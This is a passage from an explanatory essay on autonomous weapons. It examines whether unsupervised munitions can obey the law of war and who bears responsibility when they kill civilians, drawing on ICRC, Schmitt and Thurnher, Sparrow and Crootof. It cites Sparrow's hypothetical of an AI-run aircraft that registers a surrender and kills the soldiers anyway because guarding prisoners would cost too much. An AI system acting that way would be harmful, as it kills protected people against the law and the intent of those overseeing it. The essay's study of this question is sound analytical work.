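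Those two governments could begin with something smaller than a ban. CNAS (2024), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, proposes confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems to prevent incidents that might inflame a crisis. It points out that two governments can agree more easily than a hundred, and that others may follow two powerful ones. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the same institute, ran a wargame on possible rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft. Breaking Defense reports his view that the present rules are inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable. Some require round-the-clock lookouts, which an uncrewed vessel cannot have, and others cover only crewed craft. If the two governments agreed on how close an armed drone may come to a foreign ship, each navy could check the other's compliance on its own radar, though the rule would not settle who controls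 the drone's weapons.

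## Whether an unsupervised weapon can obey the law of war

International humanitarian law contains no article on autonomous weapons in general. Most of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the treaty, but customary law binds states whether or not they have joined. Schmitt and Thurnher, who then taught law at the US Naval War College, treat most of these rules as customary in *Out of the Loop* (2013). The rules apply to people, since a munition cannot commit a breach. The practical question is therefore whether a commander can launch a weapon, lose all contact with it and still have followed the rules.

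A few weapons are unlawful however they are used. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the example of biological weapons, which are unlawful even against enemy troops, whereas a rifle is lawful even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it. An autonomous weapon would be unlawful in itself if nobody could direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), this is likely to be true of weapons that keep learning after activation and change what they attack, because users could not know what they would strike. Legal reviews before adoption should catch such weapons. The legality of other autonomous weapons depends on how, where and against what a commander uses them, under the rules of distinction, proportionality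 and precautions in attack.

### Distinction

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times, and Articles 51 and 52 forbid attacks on civilians and civilian objects. The attacker has to know whether the target will be lawful when the weapon strikes, and cannot tell this from a uniform alone. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting (Article 51(3)), and combatants gain protection when they surrender or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless (Article 41).

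States have not agreed on a way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France interpret a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to raise it to fire. Engineers could train software to recognise white flags and raised hands, but a man waving a shirt from a ditch would survive only if the software could recognise that he was surrendering.

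Wounded fighters are also hard to recognise. They may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or crawl towards the enemy to get treatment, which could look like an advance from above. Suppose an army sends two munitions to the same trench. The first wounds four men, and the second arrives a minute later, programmed to detect the same shapes. Unless it can detect that the men are out of the fight, it will attack people who are now protected. The ICRC warns that using such weapons in swarms could violate Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

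Armies may use artillery even though a shell cannot recognise surrender either, but the comparison between artillery and an unsupervised munition becomes weaker the longer the munition flies. A gunner usually has a recent reason to think that the enemy is fighting at a particular spot, and the shell lands so soon after firing that few people have time to surrender in between. If a munition searches for six hours, any soldier in the area could be wounded or surrender during that time.

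A farmer might walk past the trench with a rifle he carries to protect his animals. *Targeting People* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, argues that detecting a firearm would not make its holder a valid target, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants to sell them for himself, but if he is helping the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities, even though a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

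Soldiers also make mistakes in such cases, and Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the law requires them to be reasonable, not perfect. A machine has one advantage, which is that it does not need to protect itself. Its designers can make it hold fire until someone shoots at it, which would probably save the farmer. This helps less with surrender, because a soldier who fired a minute ago may have given up since.

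Human Rights Watch, which wants unsupervised weapons banned, argued in 2016 that only people can interpret tone of voice, facial expression and body language well enough to judge intentions. AI now interprets images far better than it did then, so the argument is much less convincing as a claim about what software can ever do, but it still holds for cheap drones. The most capable models run in data centres, which a munition without a communications link cannot reach, and a small camera looking down through smoke may not capture a facial expression at all.

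Some objects are easier to assess. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships, military radars and missiles generally contribute by their nature, and this changes little from hour to hour. A hotel or a bus becomes a target only through its location, purpose or use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes.

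This matters for hunting supply lorries deep behind the front, where the military case for removing supervision is strongest. If the enemy moves its shells in ordinary lorries, each lorry is a lawful target only while it serves the army. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack converted utility trucks carries a high risk of striking similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Launching the weapon when the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes would be an indiscriminate attack, which Article 51(4) forbids.

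### Doubt, and why one accuracy figure cannot settle it

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. The rule on persons would prevent many attacks if it covered any doubt at all, because soldiers are rarely certain. Schmitt and Thurnher take it to forbid an attack only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. Such an attacker would consider the available information, the danger to friendly troops, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity. The permissible level of doubt therefore varies from one attack to the next, and the Protocol does not express it as a percentage.

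Schmitt and Thurnher nevertheless outline how engineers might build the rule into a weapon. The software would convert sensor readings into a score for how likely a person is to be a lawful target. A child's height would lower the score substantially, and carrying or firing a weapon would raise it. Someone would then set the score below which the weapon holds fire, and an officer might adjust it before launch, accepting more doubt in an area of heavy fighting than in a quiet one. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that developing such software would be "highly challenging". The ICRC denies that anyone can reduce these assessments to numbers. Even if the score were a perfect probability, the programmer would have to state a threshold, which a soldier deciding whether to fire never has to do. Setting it at 90 per cent, for example, would mean accepting that one in ten of the people attacked at that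 score would be civilians.

The share of flagged people who are civilians depends on the software's accuracy and also on how many people in the area are fighters. For example, software might flag 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flag 2 per cent of civilians. In an area with 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, it would flag 19 fighters and about 20 civilians, so about half of those flagged would be civilians. If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, it would flag 475 fighters and 10 civilians, so about 98 per cent of those flagged would be fighters.

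The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are fighters = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of people present who are fighters, s is the share of fighters that the software flags, and f is the share of civilians that it wrongly flags. Engineers can improve s and f, but p depends on who happens to be in the area. To reach 98 per cent in the area with 20 fighters, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 2,450, instead of one in 50.

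Software that mistakes a farmer with a rifle for a fighter will probably make the same mistake if it looks again a minute later, because he is still carrying the rifle. A second look would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. A weapon that attacked only people the software had flagged twice would then attack about 18 of the 20 fighters and, on average, fewer than one civilian.

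Accuracy in one place therefore cannot show that an attack elsewhere is lawful. The same software might perform well along a front line that civilians have left, but kill as many civilians as fighters in a market town. The commander also needs a good estimate of who is in the area, one that stays accurate while the weapon searches. Even 98 per cent would not show that an attack is lawful, because the rule of doubt protects each person separately, and ten of the people flagged in the second area are civilians.

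A human sentry with the same error rates would shoot the same proportion of civilians. But a sentry can wait, move to get a better view or call out, while an unsupervised munition can do only what its designers provided for.

### Proportionality and the hours after launch

An attack on a lawful target may still be unlawful because of the civilians nearby. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attack that was expected to kill five civilians but unpredictably kills fifteen. It complies with the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive.

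The attacker thus needs to estimate who will be near the target and what destroying it will be worth. Software can help estimate the civilian harm. American forces already use a procedure that estimates casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher are sure that engineers could program an autonomous weapon to do something similar. But this procedure determines only how senior the approving officer must be, and that officer still has to decide whether the target is worth the expected deaths.

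The value of a target depends on the course of the war. A tank firing on friendly troops matters more than the same tank far from the front, and a headquarters matters more at the start of a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that a person could set a maximum number of civilian deaths for each type of target before launch. They thought one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in an intense war. A commander who thought the tank did not justify any civilian deaths, and who could not change the setting, should not send the weapon. They expected later systems to adjust the limit themselves, for example by raising it for a concentration of tanks, but doubted that machines would soon judge military advantage well on their own.

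A limit of this kind relies on a judgment that may be hours old when the weapon strikes. Suppose that at six in the morning a rocket launcher in the valley is firing on the brigade, and the road beside it is empty. The commander launches a munition that can search for six hours. By eleven the launcher's crew has run out of rockets and is driving home, and families are using the road again. An attack would now be expected to harm more civilians and bring less military advantage, but the munition is still operating on the commander's judgment from six o'clock.

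A shorter search is considerably safer for civilians. Suppose civilian cars come along at random, on average one every five hours. The chance of at least one appearing is about 10 per cent during a half-hour search and about 70 per cent during a six-hour search. Real traffic is less regular than this, and people who are fleeing tend to arrive together, but a longer search is still riskier. Schmitt and Thurnher, who defend these weapons, accept that using one generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last set its limits. They add that some older weapons have a similar delay, such as an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. Unlike a munition that is still searching for a target, however, the missile flies to one that someone has chosen.

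Whether the commander in the valley has broken the law depends partly on what counts as an "attack". Article 49(1) defines attacks as violent acts against the enemy, even defensive ones, but this definition does not settle when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. One view is that it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anyone in its area who fits the target profile. The ICRC also puts the start at activation, and treats each engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack.

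If the attack begins at activation, a person can at least assess it, though the assessment is demanding. In the ICRC's view, the commander must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. It was foreseeable that families would return to the road by late morning, so the six-hour launch was probably unlawful. If the road had been closed for months and the families' return had been a complete surprise, the same deaths might involve no breach.

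Human Rights Watch rejects this approach, arguing that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack, and that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the strike. On this view, nobody assesses the proportionality of an unsupervised strike, because the commander is absent and the machine cannot exercise human judgment. This reading would rule out most unsupervised weapons, but it is hard to reconcile with the use of ordinary long-range missiles, whose users also have to judge proportionality in advance.

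Another dispute is over how many strikes a commander may count together when weighing military advantage against civilian harm. Britain, Germany, the United States and several other countries consider the advantage expected from the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this where the strikes belong to one concerted operation, such as an attack by several loitering munitions on the radars of a single air-defence system. Destroying one radar may bring little advantage by itself but a great deal if it opens the way for aircraft. When munitions attack unrelated lorries across a province for a week, the strikes have no such common aim, so the commander has to justify the expected civilian harm of each one separately. Otherwise an army could excuse almost any civilian death by pointing to the value of the whole campaign.

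### Precautions and the civilian who walks in after launch

Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one whose destruction endangers civilians least. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude, for instance, that a commander should send a reconnaissance drone ahead of an autonomous weapon if it would measurably improve identification. The commander need not do so if the risk to the drone is too great or other operations need it more.

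These duties continue after launch. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose a woman walks up to the rocket launcher two hours after the munition has taken off. The duty is clear if somebody is watching and has a working link. But if nobody is watching, her presence becomes apparent to no one, and arguably the duty never arises. That would be a strange result, because a commander could escape the duty by choosing a weapon that sends back no information.

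According to the ICRC, a commander may breach the law by choosing an autonomous weapon. Using one does not excuse the commander from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If a supervised drone could have done the job and someone could have called off the attack, the law may require the commander to use the drone. A timer that switches the munition off is useful, but does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

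Schmitt and Thurnher hold that an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a human-controlled one would be expected to cause less civilian damage with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator. They apply the same rule to human-controlled weapons. An autonomous weapon with better sensors might endanger fewer civilians than a crewed aircraft, and a ban would then leave a commander free to use the more harmful weapon.

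The result depends on what the army has available. If jamming is heavy and the brigade has no fibre-optic drones, a supervised attack may not be feasible. Schmitt and Thurnher compare the autonomous weapon only with other "readily available systems", so an army that buys only unsupervised munitions would have fewer alternatives to consider and would find it easier to justify using them. This is a weakness in the rule, because a procurement office may have made the most important decision about precautions years earlier.

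### Whether existing law requires a human decision

In 2025 the chair of the CCW's expert group asked governments whether complying with the law always requires direct human control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise their judgment earlier (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

Schmitt and Thurnher say that an unsupervised weapon can obey the law of war. In their view, the law governs what attackers may do and to whom, and requires the decision to attack to be reasonable, but does not require a person to be involved when force is used. People still make the subjective judgments when they program the weapon, set its limits and send it into a particular place. The machine only checks whether those limits permit a strike. Because people make these choices, Schmitt and Thurnher find it somewhat misleading to call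 such a weapon "out of the loop".

Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, goes further and denies that targeting decisions involve subjective value judgments that a machine could not make. Sassòli argues that machines might improve respect for the law if they could one day perceive what the law requires them to know, apply its rules and do nothing their makers did not want. One of the strict conditions is that the system must constantly receive new information about military advantage, so that it can identify military targets and apply proportionality. A munition cut off by jamming cannot receive this information. The argument therefore gives little support to weapons meant to operate when cut off, which are the kind armies have the best military reason to want. A more recent defence, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), acknowledges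 "very real limitations" in today's autonomous weapons but regards the weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare.

The ICRC holds that the rules presuppose human judgment about the particular context. Its best textual evidence is that Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. It also argues that the words "excessive" and "definite", in the tests for harm and advantage, call for an evaluation that machines may inform but people must make. The ICRC concludes that people must be able to assess all possible strikes in advance, but not that somebody must approve every shot. In its view, people can make that assessment only under tight limits on targets, area and time, and they also need to be able to intervene where circumstances may change.

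Hughes (2020) takes a middle position in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, arguing that existing law is sufficient in most cases but that machines will never be able to make the qualitative judgments it requires. Hughes concludes that humans must make the key decisions beforehand, and divides their control into four layers: the political decision to fight with such weapons, the review and approval of the weapon, the technical decisions about how it recognises targets and civilians, and the tactical decisions about each attack.

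The claim that existing law always requires a person at the moment of force is weak. No article of the Protocol contains this requirement, and it would also outlaw weapons that armies have used lawfully for decades. In a 1996 CCW protocol on landmines, states applied several of the rules on attacks to the laying of a mine, long before anyone steps on it. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and asks for a new treaty to settle the matter.

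The claim that someone must know enough at launch to judge every likely strike is much stronger. Schmitt and Thurnher's reasonableness test leads to nearly the same requirement, because launching a weapon is hardly reasonable when the commander has little idea what it will hit.

The disagreement is greater about future weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher would let a commander rely on software that recognised surrender as reliably as a good soldier does, so for them better technology could remove the obstacle. The ICRC would welcome the improvement but would still want a person to determine whether the attack was lawful, so its objection is partly one of principle. A separate dispute is whether the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, adds a further prohibition.

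### Weapons and settings that both sides would accept

Boulanin and colleagues found that experts in both camps want controls on the weapon and its surroundings, as well as human supervision, whatever they think about the future of the technology. The camps disagree about how much of this control better technology could replace.

Both would accept a ship's defence against missiles on the open sea. The targets are military by nature, an exclusion zone keeps civilians away, and the engagement is over in seconds, so the judgment made at activation does not have time to go out of date. Similar cases are a weapon that recognises one type of enemy submarine by its sound, or a munition that searches an empty stretch of desert for military radars for a few minutes. If nobody can supervise such a weapon, the ICRC would also require it to destroy or disable itself once it has served its purpose. Sari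 (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against objects such as missiles and military aircraft, where few civilians are present.

Both the ICRC and Schmitt and Thurnher should also reject a weapon that searches a town all afternoon for people with rifles. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations, and proposes a ban on such weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher oppose a ban, but their own tests would rule out this weapon because doubt about each person would be high, the settings would soon be out of date, and a supervised weapon would usually be available.

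Human Rights Watch objects that weapons defended for narrow lawful uses end up being used more widely. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, used to say that armies could lawfully drop them on an isolated target in the desert. Armies then used them in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This objection is about how armies behave, and does not settle whether a strike in the desert is lawful. But the move beyond isolated targets may already have begun, since drones that can choose their own targets are now attacking lorries on Ukrainian roads. If nobody approves the targets, the legality of those attacks depends on whether the software can tell an army lorry from a civilian one and on who else is using the road that day, and a commander who knows neither has no lawful basis for the launch.

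## Who is responsible when a machine picks the victim

If that commander launches anyway and the munition kills a family fleeing in an ordinary lorry, their relatives will want to know who is responsible, and by "responsible" they could mean any of four things.

| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | Who can bear it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Wrong conduct without a good excuse | People | Blame, remorse, an apology |
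| Criminal guilt | A crime, committed in the state of mind that the law specifies | Mainly people | Conviction and punishment |
| Civil liability | Usually carelessness; under strict liability, only harm | People, companies and sometimes governments | Compensation |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law by a state's forces or others acting for it | States | Reparation, such as compensation or a formal apology |

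A government may owe compensation for a killing even if nobody committed a crime, so a death can leave a gap in one row of the table but not in another. The term "responsibility gap" usually refers to the first two rows and means a wrongful death for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Victims may want more than a government's money because, as Human Rights Watch (2015) explains, punishing an individual deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned, and makes them less likely to blame a whole people.

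### Sparrow's argument

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* credits the philosopher Robert Sparrow with the fullest version of the objection that nobody would be left to punish. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no targeting error. The system has registered the surrender and kills the soldiers anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow argues as follows:

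1. A just war requires that, for each death, there is someone whom others can fairly hold responsible.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control the weapon's choice.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence the weapon's choice but do not determine it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

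Sparrow defends the opening premise mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. Courts also need a culprit to enforce the law of war. But Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. The premise is therefore partly a claim about how often nobody is responsible, which better engineering could change.

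Others doubt that accountability should come before saving lives. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) cites Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who would not give up a weapon's concrete benefits for the sake of individual accountability. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) adds that a commander who refuses to use AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm may also have "dirty hands". Putting accountability first is therefore least convincing for a weapon that would spare many civilians.

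Sparrow would blame programmers only for negligence. If the manufacturer has warned that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army takes on that risk. He compares blaming the makers of a weapon that learns from experience to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The comparison doesn't fit the drones now in use well, because their makers can test the software on a hundred thousand pictures and withhold it if it fails, which parents cannot do with a child. A team that trained its software on too few pictures of civilian lorries, or hid bad test results, has done wrong in the ordinary way. It may be hard to establish who in the team was at fault, but Crootof points out that courts regularly settle such questions.

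The premise that the machine itself cannot be held responsible is the safest. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, imprisoning it and destroying it, and concludes that none of these would be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that evoked sympathy. Such a robot would matter as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would achieve nothing. No one seriously attributes such suffering to the small computer in a drone.

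The remaining candidate is the commander. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy means only that its behaviour is not fully predictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer accepts that some shells will miss and takes responsibility for them. In 2007 Sparrow put existing weapons in this category and directed the argument at later machines that would really choose their own targets. Such machines would resemble child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not fully control but are too young to be blamed for them.

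A drone whose software matches shapes in a camera image to a target profile is much more like the shell than the child, so by Sparrow's own reasoning the argument hardly applies to the drones described in Ukraine. It would apply better to a weapon that revised its priorities during a mission, but such a weapon would probably be unlawful anyway.

### Tolerable risk, control and the decision to launch

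*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) rejects the comparison with child soldiers, even for advanced machines. Whoever gives a weapon to someone unfit to use it is responsible for the result. Nobody doubts, for example, that Joseph Kony is responsible for the killings carried out by children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed.

They accept that a smaller gap remains, and explain it using the example of a bridge. Engineers must build the bridge to a required degree of reliability, its "tolerance level", which might cover vehicles of up to five tons. If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the concrete contains too much sand, the engineer is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood brings it down, nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build a stronger bridge. A weapon's tolerance level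 might similarly permit one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants. Regulators would be responsible for setting the level, engineers for meeting it, and commanders for staying within the approved conditions of use. Even if they all did their jobs, some civilians would still die, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

Civilians never agreed to this risk, so it must be fair to them, and a lower death toll does not make it fair. Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, which means about 40 deaths. One policy halves everybody's risk and leaves 20 deaths. Another leaves 11 deaths but raises the risk to one million people fivefold, and those people could reasonably object. An autonomous weapon must therefore expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and to as little as the technology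 allows.

This reply works well against the claim that a weapon is impermissible if it causes any death without a culprit, since bridges and medicines also cause such deaths. It is a weaker defence of the weapons that armies most want. The strongest military reason for removing supervision is to attack lorries that supervised weapons cannot reach. Without the new weapon, those lorries might not be attacked at all, so it may increase the risk to civilians on the same roads. Those civilians also have no vote in the country that sets the tolerance level.

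In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) challenges the claim that the commander lacks control. By Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gave the order, and in none where the commander did not. The commander therefore does not control whether the munition hits one particular lorry, because in a slightly different situation it would have hit another or none. But the commander does control whether there is a munition in the air that may hit some lorry. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but is obviously responsible.

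Himmelreich means that the commander is answerable, which is a weaker claim than saying the commander is to blame. If a mountain-rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber and one of the rangers dies, the leader has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, even if it was right. Commanders can also foresee that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes, so they cannot excuse one by saying they did not expect it.

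This defeats the third premise as Sparrow states it, but it gives the relatives less than they may want. The commander controls only whether to launch, and so can explain why the risk seemed worth taking but not why anyone chose to kill their family, because nobody did. Himmelreich also does not settle when a commander is to blame as well as answerable. The comparison with the rescue makes the launch look easier to justify than it is, because the climber stood to gain from the attempt and the family in the lorry did not.

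A simpler view is that a commander is to blame for launching an unpredictable weapon, whatever it hits. People blame a drunk driver for a death the driver could no longer prevent, because the driver freely chose to get into the car. This view is right about a commander who knew nothing about the traffic on the road. It does not cover a careful commander whose well-tested weapon attacks the wrong vehicle once in a thousand strikes, because launching that weapon may be reasonable.

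If one strike in a thousand hits the wrong target, an army that makes 10,000 strikes should expect around ten such errors. No commander could tell which strikes would go wrong, but whoever approved the programme could foresee the total, so officials and ministers would have to answer for those deaths.

Most of Sparrow's argument fails as an objection to present weapons. If commanders know that a weapon is too unpredictable to foresee what it will attack, they are to blame for launching it. If it is predictable, its rare failures are accidents of a kind that artillery has always caused. A responsibility gap remains when a commander reasonably but wrongly believes that a weapon is reliable. Many people may each have contributed a little to that belief, through a rushed test, an optimistic report or an unannounced software update. Large organisations have always failed in this way, and better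 procedures could make such failures rarer.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A commander may deserve blame without being a war criminal. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causing a death from legal responsibility for it, which also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Crootof explains that war crimes are serious violations of the law of war committed "willfully", which international courts have generally understood to include recklessness. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I describes a reckless person as one who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". Ordinary negligence, where someone does not think about the risk, does not meet this standard.

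Recklessness may be enough for some courts, but the International Criminal Court may require more. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, its founding treaty, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision applies. The accused must mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This wording is narrower than the wilfulness standard, though Crootof treats the two as the same. A commander who thought there was a one-in-five chance of hitting a civilian lorry, and accepted that risk, was arguably reckless but did not know that the lorry would be hit.

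Both standards favour commanders who avoid finding out how a weapon performs. Prosecutors will struggle to prove recklessness against a commander who never asked for the test results. The ICRC's commentary treats a failure to seek precise information as culpable negligence, but the only penalty it requires is disciplinary. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while operating without human supervision.

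Under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors can also charge commanders over crimes committed by their subordinates. It covers superiors who have effective control over a subordinate, know or have reason to know of the crime, and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Crootof finds that the doctrine does not fit autonomous weapons. A munition cannot commit a crime, so the commander has no crime to prevent. The commander also cannot punish the munition, or stop it without a communications link.

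The knowledge requirement is also hard to apply. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that commanders have "reason to know" only once they receive information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. It is unclear whether a wrong strike by one drone would put commanders on notice about every drone with the same software. It probably should, because identical copies share their faults in a way that soldiers do not.

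Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, likewise finds command responsibility unworkable for autonomous weapons. Sassòli, whom Crootof cites, thinks a commander's liability for such a weapon would be closer to direct responsibility. If so, prosecutors would do better to set aside command responsibility and investigate what the commander knew at launch.

### Who could answer for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

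Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, where the Russian drone's apparent targets were propane tanks at a petrol station. A prosecutor might not need to answer that, because intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object is itself a war crime. If the people who chose the petrol station knew it was an ordinary one, they meant to attack a civilian object, and it is no defence that software steered the drone. The harm they expected to bystanders would matter to the case only if the station was a lawful target, for example because it supplied the Ukrainian army.

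The developers could be guilty if they deliberately wrote software for attacks on civilian fuel tanks. If they wrote bad steering software that could not get the drone around a building, they were negligent at most. Nvidia, whose module the drone carried, is even less likely to be guilty of a crime unless it knew how the buyer would use the module.

The operators are obvious suspects if they knew what they were attacking, but less so if they were given only an armed drone and a set of coordinates. A commander who knowingly ordered an attack on a civilian petrol station would be directly guilty. If the station was a lawful target, the prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew the attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. That would be difficult but possible, because anyone who tries to ignite propane in a city should expect people to be nearby.

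If the attack broke the law, Russia is responsible as a state and owes full reparation, even if no individual has been convicted. But the suspects are presumably in Russia, which is unlikely to hand them over or pay.

### Repairs

One remedy would be to make negligence a war crime, for which there is some precedent. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence, after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill enemy wounded. The Netherlands and Azerbaijan allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, has proposed "procurement responsibility" for the officials who review and buy a weapon, since they could foresee the ten wrong strikes in 10,000.

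Crootof opposes treating negligence as a war crime. She argues that fatal mistakes are so common in war that every commander would become a criminal, prosecutors would have to pick cases for political reasons, and the term "war crime" would lose its force. This is a strong objection to punishing every careless mistake, but a weaker one to punishing an official who ignored failed tests.

Armies could also name one officer in advance to answer for everything a particular weapon does. United States Army regulations already make commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do", as Himmelreich notes. A named officer would have a good reason to demand proper tests and tight limits, and victims' relatives would have somebody to question. But agreeing to answer for a crime does not make the officer guilty of it, and the officer could easily become a scapegoat, much as supervisors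 sometimes take the blame for errors they could not have prevented. The arrangement suits discipline better than criminal trials, because an army can dismiss an officer or withdraw a weapon without proving a crime. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, regards administrative accountability as an overlooked option.

Any of these measures would need evidence. Akkus lists as an advantage of autonomous weapons that they leave a digital footprint, which could help bring criminals to justice. But a drone that flies without a link may leave no record of the strike itself. Before launch, the army could at least log the target profile, the search area, the time limit, the software version and the name of the person who approved them. The log would show what the commander knew, which a recklessness charge depends on. But a careful commander would still not be guilty, and the army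 under suspicion would keep the log.

Company liability would give developers a financial reason to find faults before the weapon is used. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty to include it and complains that the text agreed by the CCW's expert group assigns companies no responsibility. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Suing companies in domestic courts can also be difficult. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects if the government approved the design and the company disclosed the dangers it knew of. Company liability also does little for victims when the weapon worked as specified and the army used it badly.

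Crootof proposes making states pay for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the victim can claim compensation. A war tort would be a serious violation of the law of war for which a state is responsible whether or not any individual is guilty. Crootof compares the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many strangers and courts responded by developing accident law. The state is a sensible defendant because it chooses the weapons, can insist on safer ones, and has the money to compensate victims. International law already holds states responsible for violations by their forces, so governments would mainly have to clarify how it applies. Crootof also argues for strict liability.

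Some deaths would still fall outside this scheme. Crootof (2022) points out in *War Torts* that nobody is liable for unintended harm from a lawful attack, whatever weapon is used and however many civilians die.

Strict state liability that also covered lawful attacks would come closest to closing the legal gap, because victims would not need to find a culprit. For the same reason, it would do little to address Sparrow's moral complaint. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee, "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits", and a rich state might simply pay the price. The victims' families would receive money and perhaps an apology, but there would still be nobody who had decided to kill their relatives. The philosopher John Danaher calls the result a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but cannot find anyone who deserves it.

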